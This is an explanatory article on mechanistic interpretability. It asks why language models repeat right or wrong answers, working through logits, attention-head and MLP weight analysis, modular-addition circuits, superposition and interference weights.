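# Explaining from a language model's weights why it repeats correct or incorrect answers

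## Weights, activations and what it means for a model to repeat an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights (or parameters), a very large set of numbers that are adjusted in training and don't change when people use the model afterwards. Someone who asks the same question twenty times will often get the same answer each time, and that answer may be right or wrong. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain such behaviour by working out which parts of the network produce it and how. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

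### How a model arrives at one word

Most language models today are transformers, a type of neural network with a stack of similar layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, open with the words "A report about the Impressionists has" and ask why a model writes "has" there instead of "have". The case is handy because a plural noun sits right next to a verb that has to be singular. The prediction of the verb goes like this:

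1. The program splits "A report about the Impressionists" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token.
2. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that exists once per token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it.
3. Attention heads, several in each layer, move information between positions. A head working at the last position scores the positions up to that point, takes a weighted mix of what it reads there, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream at the last position. One pair of weight matrices settles where the head looks, and another pair settles what it copies.
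4. The layer's feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately. An MLP neuron compares the stream with a pattern held in its input weights, switches on to the extent that the two match, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by that amount.
5. After the last layer, the program multiplies the stream at the last position by one more matrix, the unembedding, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities, and the program draws a token.

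Then the whole pass runs again with the new token at the end of the text.

The additions in steps 2 to 4 matter a great deal for what follows. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the final vector is a plain sum, and so are the logits:

```
final vector = token embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP blocks
logits       = final vector × unembedding matrix
```

As Ferrando and colleagues point out, this gives each component a direct share of the logit for "has" and of the logit for "have". This share is only part of the component's effect. A head in an early layer may add nothing useful to either logit directly and still determine which is higher, because neurons in later layers respond to its output.

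### Weights, activations, features, circuits

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a forward pass produces, such as the state of the residual stream or how strongly a neuron switches on. They change with every input, while the weights do not. Researchers call the scores that a head uses to mix positions "attention weights", but these are activations too, because the model computes them anew for every prompt.

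A weight affects an answer only through activations. A neuron's output vector may strongly favour "have", but if the neuron stays off for a given prompt, that vector contributes nothing. So many more weights could push towards an answer than do on any one prompt.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that people can interpret and that the model encodes in its activations. For the token "dog", these might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular behaviour. The review's example is the induction circuit, a pair of linked attention heads that Elhage and colleagues found in a very small model. Given the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", with "Dursley" split into "D", "urs"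 and "ley", the two heads together predict "urs" as the next token. The first head writes into the stream at "urs" the information that the previous token was "D". The second head, at the final "D", uses that information to attend to "urs" and raises the logit for "urs".

Few components can be described this neatly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things. This is consistent with superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Researchers therefore rely heavily on experiments. The simplest is ablation, in which they remove a component or set its output to zero and see how this affects the answer.

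### From logits to a recurring answer

Suppose a model gets the Impressionists sentence wrong, with a logit of 5 for "have", 3 for "has", 1 for "had" and negligible scores for everything else. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Before that step, the logits are divided by a setting called temperature, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles every gap between them.

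| Token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| have | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| has | 3 | 12% | 2% |
| had | 1 | 2% | under 0.1% |

With a lead of two logits, the wrong verb "have" appears in most samples. The chance that ten samples in a row all give "have" is about 24 percent at temperature 1 and about 83 percent at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature never changes which token has the highest logit, so if that token is wrong, the model repeats the error more often. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit would leave the table unchanged. An explanation of this kind of repeated answer therefore has to show where the token's lead came from.

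Hosted models often give different text for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the top token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a graphics processor returns exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times. According to a passage from it that Willison (2025) quotes, the text varies because the load on the server varies, and with it the number of requests the server handles in one batch. A different batch size changes how the machine carries out the sums, which slightly changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied tokens comes out on top. These differences should be far too small to overturn a lead of two logits.

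Repetition is harder to explain when answers are longer than one token. If a model writes out its reasoning first, many different texts can end in the same final answer, and the probability of that answer is the sum of the probabilities of those texts. The model may then repeat an answer even though no single token had a decisive lead over the alternatives.

### Three things people mean by "repeats"

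The table illustrates repetition over samples, where the wording of the question stays the same. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked several OpenAI models each short factual question 100 times at temperature 1. Answers that came up more often were more often correct, which would make repetition a decent sign that an answer is true. For one model, o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy.

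Later measurements on harder questions are less encouraging. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions. GPT-4.1 chose the same option in at least 80 percent of its samples for 77 percent of the entries, and that option was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. These figures are imprecise because the runs came from 53 students who wrote their own prompts and did not log the model version. A small rerun with a logged version again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than its smaller version but no more accurate. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that on the few questions frontier models missed in the American law-school admission test, they typically chose the same wrong answer in all five samples.

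A model repeats some wrong answers but not others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors three times and got three different wrong dates. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Plausibly, something in the network favoured those two counts and nothing favoured any particular date, but the answers alone cannot settle that. Ding lists several possible causes of a repeated answer, including real certainty, a memorised shortcut, a shared misconception and a preference for one position in the list of options, which all look alike from the outside.

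A model can give the same answer every time a question is sampled and still change it when the question is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to paraphrase questions from four benchmarks, filtered out paraphrases that shifted the meaning, and tested 13 models with deterministic decoding to remove sampling randomness. Overall accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, but up to 23 percent of questions got a different grade in their original wording than in the majority of wordings, and up to 47 percent of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found somewhat more stability on multiple-choice questions, where on average about 70 to 85 percent kept a single answer across six versions. A mechanism found on one wording may therefore not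 operate on another.

The remaining sense is the repetition loop, a stretch of text that a model keeps producing within one response.

### Why "the weights are fixed" explains so little

A model's weights are fixed, so the same input gives the same logits, apart from rounding. But the same weights also produce the scattered birthdays, the correct answers and the answers that change when the question is reworded, so fixed weights cannot explain what distinguishes the recurring errors. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues more generally that without some interpretation, one can only name the vectors as the representations and the forward pass as the algorithm, which is trivially correct for any network.

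Qwen3, a family of open models, can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, using the same weights. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples per problem in each mode and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two model sizes, five benchmarks). For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Several of the individual differences are within the noise, but the pattern held when Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. Because both modes use the same weights, the explanation for this difference has to involve what the network computes on the way to the answer.

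There are at least three better ways to explain why the model keeps writing "have". One is to name the component responsible, such as a particular head in a particular layer that raises the logit of "have". Another is to describe the procedure, for instance that the network takes the verb's number from the nearest noun instead of from the subject. A third is to identify what in training produced this behavior, perhaps a great many sentences in which the nearest noun *was* the subject.

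The distinction between component and procedure resembles one that the neuroscientist David Marr drew between levels of analysis. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies Marr's distinction to subject-verb agreement. There, "a set of neurons encodes the number of the subject" is a claim about implementation, while "the model locates the subject, identifies its number and then picks the verb" is a claim about the algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that neural networks blur this line, and real explanations often mix the two. It still matters which kind of claim an experiment supports, because ablating a head may stop the model from producing an answer without revealing what the head was doing.

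An account of a model's training can be informative without explaining what happens inside the network. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models with public training data and found that they answer factual questions more accurately when the entity asked about appears more often in that data. This correlation helps predict which facts a model will get right, but it doesn't identify the attention heads or neurons involved.

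### Right and wrong answers from the same training

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to give high probability to text like that in a large corpus. This favors true statements only to the extent that they are common in the corpus or follow from common patterns in it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model would make errors even if its training corpus contained no false statements. They turn the model into a classifier that calls a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this classifier cannot tell real birthdays from invented ones, a model whose probabilities fit the corpus well must put a good share of its probability on invented ones. Roughly, they show that the rate of errors in generated text is at least twice the classifier's error rate. For facts with no pattern behind them, they recover an earlier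 bound. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would fit the corpus badly. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks favour guessing because they score a blank no higher than a wrong answer.

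The argument is about error rates, not whether a particular error will recur. It does imply that wrong answers need not come from a fault separate from the mechanism that produces right ones. The attention heads and neurons that complete a sentence with the correct date could just as well complete it with a plausible but wrong one. It takes an experiment to find out whether they do in a given case.

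### What an explanation has to do

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach practical goals such as controlling it. They describe three steps: split the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them. Researchers disagree about how much of the network an account must cover to count as mechanistic. Rai and colleagues accept any work that describes a model's internals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a falsifiable causal account of the process from end to end, so an experiment showing that one attention head is important would not be enough.

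The definition requires an explanation of a recurring answer to predict both the model's answers to new questions and the effects of interventions in the network. Suppose someone claims that a certain head copies the grammatical number of the nearest noun to the verb. Then the model should wrongly continue "The reports about the painter" with "has", but continue "A report about the painter" correctly. Ablating the head should shrink the lead of "have" over "has" in the original sentence. Replacing the head's output with its output when the nearest noun is singular should make "has" more likely.

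Neither demand is enough alone. The rule about the nearest noun might predict every answer correctly even if the named head played no part in producing them, since someone could guess the rule from the answers without examining the network. An ablation can also spoil an answer by damaging the network in general, so the experimenter has to check that the model's answers on unrelated sentences stay the same.

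## What can be read from the weights without running the model

A researcher can do part of a transformer's arithmetic in advance. When one weight matrix feeds into another with nothing nonlinear between them, multiplying the two gives a single matrix that applies to every input. Elhage and colleagues used this to analyze transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. They ignored the rescaling steps between layers, as do most of the studies below.

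### The two products of an attention head

Each head has four weight matrices. W_Q turns the stream at the current position into a query vector, and W_K turns the stream at every available position into a key vector. The dot product of a query and a key is the score for that position. W_V extracts a value vector from each position, and W_O converts the weighted mix of values into the vector that the head adds to the stream. Queries affect nothing except through their dot products with keys, and W_O always follows W_V, so the four matrices matter only as two products:

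```
query-key product:     W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K     score  = x_currentᵀ W_QK x_source
output-value product:  W_OV = W_O W_V      output = W_OV x_source, weighted by attention
```

In the first layer, ignoring position, each x is a token's embedding, a column of the embedding matrix W_E. The product W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E is then a table with one attention score for every pair of tokens. The product W_U W_OV W_E, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers each token's logit.

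In a toy example, a model has a vocabulary of three names and a two-dimensional residual stream. Its embeddings are three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The output-value product doubles any vector it receives, and the unembedding compares the result with the same three vectors.

```
            Anna    Ben    Cara
W_E  =   [   1     -0.5   -0.5  ]
         [   0      0.87  -0.87 ]

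W_U W_OV W_E  =  2 W_Eᵀ W_E  =

                     attended token
                   Anna    Ben    Cara
logit of Anna        2     -1      -1
logit of Ben        -1      2      -1
logit of Cara       -1     -1       2
```

The positive diagonal makes this a copying head. If the head puts 70 percent of its attention on Anna, 20 percent on Ben and 10 percent on Cara, it adds 1.1 to Anna's logit and subtracts 0.4 from Ben's and 0.7 from Cara's. If the doubling product had the opposite sign, the head would suppress whichever name it attended to.

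With 50,000 tokens, a real table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect this way. Elhage and colleagues therefore summarized the table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and that number is the eigenvalue. In the example, the matrix turns "Anna minus Ben" into three times itself, and the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0. A positive eigenvalue means that some group of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. The test isn't conclusive, because some matrices with only positive eigenvalues still lower the logits of some tokens they are supposed to copy.

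A search for the largest entries in the tables found a pattern more relevant to recurring errors. In a one-layer model, a head can learn that "keep … in" often continues with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". The query-key table makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". The output-value table then raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" when the head attends to "keep". Because that table does not take the current word into account, the head must also promote the incorrect "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

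In this case, the weights completely explain this head's part in the error. The same entries favour both the right and the wrong continuation, so anyone with the two tables could predict the mistake before the model makes it. Elhage and colleagues often found such cases, but they chose their examples partly because they were interesting and did not measure how much the errors reduced accuracy.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

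Heads in the second layer read a stream that the first layer has already changed, so some of their products run through two heads. The induction circuit from the "Dursley" example depends on one such product. The second head's keys pick up what the first head wrote about the previous token, a connection known as K-composition. Along this path, the score for a source position is

```
score = e_currentᵀ · W_QK(second head) · W_OV(first head) · e_before
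```

where e_current is the embedding of the current token and e_before is the embedding of the token just before the source position. If this product is large when the two tokens match, the second head attends to whatever followed the current token last time.

Suppose that this matching table and the second head's output-value table both equal the table of names above, and that the text so far is "Anna Ben Cara Anna". Ben scores 2 because it comes right after Anna. Cara and the last Anna score −1 because they follow other names, and the first Anna scores 0 because nothing comes before it. Softmax then gives Ben 81 percent of the attention. Copying adds about 1.4 to Ben's logit and lowers the other two, which puts Ben about two logits ahead. The calculation works the same way for any names, so the circuit would continue any sequence that had occurred before, whether true or false.

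In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables, as the theory requires. The heads also worked when the researchers ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Their published diagram of the connections between heads was wrong because of a bug in their matrix library. The corrected version showed more composition than they first reported, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

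Weight products are much less informative in bigger models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers, many of them with MLP blocks. They found weight analysis "much more complicated" in models with these blocks and instead identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. They investigated whether these heads are the main reason that models predict text better when they have more preceding text. They rate the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models.

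### Reading a neuron through the vocabulary

Each neuron in an MLP block has a fixed output vector *v*. Multiplying *v* by W_U gives one number per token, the amount the neuron adds to that token's logit per unit of activation. This is the neuron's whole effect in the last layer, apart from rescaling, but only its direct effect in earlier layers.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested whether such lists make sense to people. They drew ten random neurons per layer from GPT-2 and from a model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens and described any pattern shared by at least four of those tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

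| | Share of top tokens that fit a pattern, real neurons | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-2 | 37% | 16% |

The comparison with random vectors is needed because people find patterns in almost any list of words. The neurons' top tokens fitted a pattern more often than the random vectors' did, but in GPT-2 nearly two thirds of them fitted none. Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed some patterns, since the task is hard and took them eight and a half minutes per neuron. The lists also have some practical use, since turning up ten neurons chosen from them cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

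Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to every kind of weight in GPT-2, including the input weights of neurons and all four matrices of the attention heads. This also makes it possible to start from words and search for matching neurons. They averaged the embeddings of "cm", "kg" and "inches", ranked all neurons by how well their vectors matched the average, and found neurons related to measurement. A researcher could search in the same way for neurons that favour "have" over "has".

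They hand-picked their examples of readable heads from the 384 in the medium-sized GPT-2, so the examples don't show how many heads are readable. In a less selective test, they trained a small GPT-2 further on judging film reviews and projected the *changes* in its weights. The changes often pointed to words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Oddly, this held for the weights that read from the stream but not for those that write to it, although only the writing weights affect the logits directly.

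### Addition on a circle

The fullest account of how weights produce a right answer comes from a network that does only one kind of addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

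The network places each number on a circle. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The number *a* then sits at the angle *wa*, and going up by 113 brings it back to where it started. The computation has three stages:

```
embedding:       a → cos(wa), sin(wa)        b → cos(wb), sin(wb)

attention, MLP:  cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
                 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

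output weights:  cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
```

The last line is the contribution to the logit of a candidate answer *c*. A cosine is largest at an angle of zero, so the contribution peaks when *c* equals *a* + *b*.

A single frequency would work poorly. The network used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the results. The table gives the logit for answers at various distances from the correct one, assuming all five frequencies have equal strength, although their strengths differ somewhat in the trained network.

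| Answer is off by | Frequency 14 alone | All five added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost as high as the right one, because eight steps turn the angle through nearly a full circle. The other frequencies give that answer a lower score, which brings down its total. With all the frequencies combined, the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 16, and it scores 2.4 below the right one.

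Two of the three stages are visible in the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrix and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size. They then multiplied the MLP's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which gives the same kind of neuron-to-logit table that Geva and colleagues used for words. This table consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the rest was less than 0.55 percent of the table's size.

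The middle stage was harder to read from the weights because an MLP neuron does not multiply sines by cosines. The researchers had to run the network to confirm that the neurons together approximate the products, which accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation along each of the ten directions. Ablations gave the strongest support. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

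The network was trained on only 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised these, getting them right and most of the others wrong. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the circular method gradually took over even on the memorised sums, although the network's accuracy on both groups barely changed.

### Two procedures with the same answers

Networks trained on the same task can also end up with different mechanisms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. A version with constant attention also arranged the numbers in circles but added them differently.

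The second network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. By a standard identity, that midpoint is

```
(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · [ cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) ]
```

The bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum, so every pair with the same sum lies on one line through the centre, and the network has to find out which line it is. This is the Pizza method, named after the slices around each line. The factor in front is the distance from the centre, and it carries over into the logits:

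```
Clock:  cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza:  |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

Both formulas peak at the right answer, but the Pizza's peak shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza method cannot distinguish them, even though one pair adds to 8 and the other to 10.

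Such failures hardly show in the complete network, because it combines several circles, and two numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues exposed them by reducing the embedding to fewer circles. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right, while the Clock network got every sum right.

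The Clock and Pizza networks both have circular embeddings, so a researcher who had read the Clock paper could easily misidentify the Pizza network's procedure from its embedding weights. Zhong and colleagues told the two networks apart by running them. On isolated circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the Pizza network's logits, while the Clock formula accounted for only 75 percent.

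Recent work has mostly tried to unify these findings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from the shapes that the activations form. The difference between the formulas still matters because, although two networks may share an algorithm in outline, only the more detailed description predicts which sums a damaged Pizza network will get wrong.

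*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also finds the waves in networks that process their inputs one after another, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how training from random weights produces them in two-layer networks. All of this work is limited to modular addition. For attention heads, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the known copying head of small text models from their weights in all 15 runs.

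### From a mechanism to a guarantee

Reading a mechanism from the weights can also help prove how often a network is right. For modular addition, running the model on all 12,769 sums is a valid but long proof, and this method soon becomes impossible as the number of possible inputs grows. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs that use the mechanism. They studied small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers and derived a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights.

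The sum of five cosines illustrates the idea, though it isn't one of their proofs. When the cosines have equal strength, the formula puts the right answer at least 2.4 above every other answer, which can be shown by checking each of 56 possible distances. If someone could also show from the weights that no logit ever differs from the formula by more than 1.2, the right answer would have to have the highest logit for every pair of numbers, and there would be no need to run the model on any of them.

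The second step is harder because a proof must allow for the worst case at every stage, so small deviations that would largely cancel in practice have to be added up as if they all pointed the same way. Gross and colleagues found this build-up of unexplained error to be a main obstacle. They also found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, which suggests using the length of a proof to judge how much of a network someone has explained. Such a guarantee for a large language model would also need an exact statement of the task, which few of the questions people ask these models have.

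### Possible effects and actual ones

Even a correct product of weights describes only what one component would do to another if the first were active. Geva and colleagues express a neuron's contribution to a token's logit as a static score, which comes from the weights, times a coefficient that depends on the input. A researcher can read only the score without running the model. Attention heads have the same problem. Elhage and colleagues also point out that a head can have a weight of zero for some useful function merely because a different head already performs it, so one head's weights give a poor idea of what the model can do.

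The small networks contain clear examples of structure that does little or nothing. The embedding that Nanda and colleagues analysed has six frequencies, but the later weights make significant use of only five. Zhong and colleagues found three extra circles in their Pizza network, on which numbers that are opposite each other on the main circles sit close together. These extra circles play no significant part in the network's final predictions, and on their own they give the right answer for only 16.7 percent of sums, although they look like a remedy for the method's known weakness. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the circles helped early in training and are left over from that time. In larger models, the number of such products, or virtual weights, grows with the number of pairs of components, and most have never been matched to anything the model does.

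## Why raw weights mislead the reader

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model keeps writing "A report about the Impressionists have". She multiplies every neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, ranks the neurons by how much they raise "have" over "has", and concludes that the top neuron causes the error. That neuron may have nothing to do with the error, even if she calculated everything correctly.

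### Rescaling a neuron changes its weights and nothing else

The simplest MLP neurons use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a neuron with input weights *w*, output vector *v* and a bias *b*, which is a constant that shifts its threshold. Now multiply *w* and *b* by a positive number *c* and divide *v* by the same number:

```
before:  v · ReLU(w·x + b)

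after:   (v/c) · ReLU(c(w·x + b))  =  (v/c) · c · ReLU(w·x + b)  =  v · ReLU(w·x + b)
```

The middle step holds because ReLU(*cz*) equals *c* times ReLU(*z*) whenever *c* is positive. For every input, the neuron adds the same vector to the stream in both versions of the network, so they give identical answers.

Suppose the neuron has an activation of 2 on the Impressionists prompt, and each unit of activation adds 3 to the lead of "have", so the neuron contributes 6 to that lead. Rescaling with *c* = 10 raises the activation to 20 and lowers the effect of each unit to 0.3. The contribution is still 6, but the neuron's score in the researcher's ranking drops from 3 to 0.3. The static scores of Geva and colleagues have the same weakness, since rescaling changes a score and its coefficient by inverse factors.

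Ranking neurons by the length of *w* times the length of *v* is fairer, because rescaling doesn't change that product. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also reduces the problem, because the penalty is smallest when a neuron's input and output weights are about equally long. Neither remedy shows how strongly the neuron responds to the researcher's prompt.

Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream together. One reading first passes through a smooth relative of ReLU, and the other is used as it is. The weights of the second reading can be rescaled by a negative *c* as well as a positive one. A negative *c* flips the sign of the activation and reverses the output vector, so the neuron's effect on the stream stays the same. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore as arbitrary as its size.

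Attention heads allow still more freedom. For any invertible matrix *M*, replacing W_K with *M* W_K and W_Q with (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q leaves their product W_QK untouched, although every single entry of the two matrices may change. (Models that rotate queries and keys according to position leave less room for this.)

### A large weight may never come into play

Rescaling aside, a weight matters only on inputs that activate its source, and a virtual weight may connect two components that are never active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) mentions an earlier finding that many virtual weights between features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connected were never active together.

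A weight that appears unused in a sample of millions of tokens may still be useful, since it could matter once in a billion tokens. A weight can also have an active source and still have little effect on the output. For example, adding 3 to a token's logit changes very little if other components have put that token 15 logits behind the top token.

### Three features in two dimensions

Another problem with the toy table in the previous section is that the vectors for Anna, Ben and Cara overlap. This is unavoidable because the stream is two-dimensional and has room for only two vectors at right angles. The three vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so a later component that detects Anna by taking the dot product of the stream with Anna's vector gets −0.5 when the stream holds only Ben.

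| Names in the stream | Reading for Anna | Reading for Ben | Reading for Cara | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Anna and Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one name is present, ReLU removes the unwanted readings and the result is perfect. When two are present, both are read at half strength, and when three are present, they cancel completely. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the names rarely occur together. If each name is present 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, then another name is present in only about 2 percent of the cases where Anna is.

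In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. When most features were usually absent, the networks learned to store more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. Crowding also produces positive overlaps, which ReLU cannot remove. With five names spaced 72 degrees apart, each name produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours.

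There is evidence of such crowding in real language models. Liu, Liu and Gore of MIT examined the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, families of open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the models represented every token in the vocabulary with overlapping vectors, and the overlaps shrank in proportion to the width of the stream.

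Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, but the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features with the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the vectors are at right angles, so a rotation would give each feature its own neuron. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network has more features than neurons.

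### From "IN" to "utions"

Overlapping features lead to overlapping weights. If training strengthens the connection from one token to another, it also changes the connections between tokens with similar vectors, whether or not those changes improve the predictions. To observe this in a trained language model, Turner, Wu and Batson built one small enough to examine completely. It has one layer, a stream of 256 numbers, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on English text and code.

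They replaced the model's MLP block with a transcoder, a substitute with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and kept a correction term for whatever the transcoder got wrong. Then they multiplied out every direct connection. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, 5,120 in all, and the number of connections follows from the sizes of the tables:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
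|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21 million |
| Input to transcoder feature | 21 million |
| Transcoder feature to logit | 17 million |
| Input to logit through one of four heads | 84 million |
| Input to transcoder feature through one of four heads | 84 million |
| Query-key scores of the four heads | 105 million |
| Total | 331 million |

These weights outnumber the model's parameters by more than a hundred to one, so training could not have set them independently. For instance, the 21 million weights from inputs to logits depend on about two million trained numbers in the embedding and unembedding matrices.

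To find out which virtual weights matter, Turner and colleagues gave each one two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities would change without the weight, regardless of whether they would get better or worse. For a weight that leads directly to a logit, the formula is

```
effectiveness = ½ · average of  s² w² p(1 − p)
```

where *w* is the virtual weight, *s* is the activation of its source and *p* is the probability that the model gives the target token. The last factor is tiny for implausible tokens. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.01 percent scores 0.0002, while a weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 30 percent scores 0.026. The smaller weight is about 130 times as effective.

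Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss after removing the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so lower is better. For the same kind of weight, it works out as

```
helpfulness = average of  log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)))  +  sw, if the target token really comes next
```

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict a final "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so the second term of the formula is always zero, and the first term is negative for any positive weight. This weight can therefore only have made the model's predictions worse. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight, and they believe they are the first to demonstrate one in a trained transformer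 by measuring its effect on the training loss.

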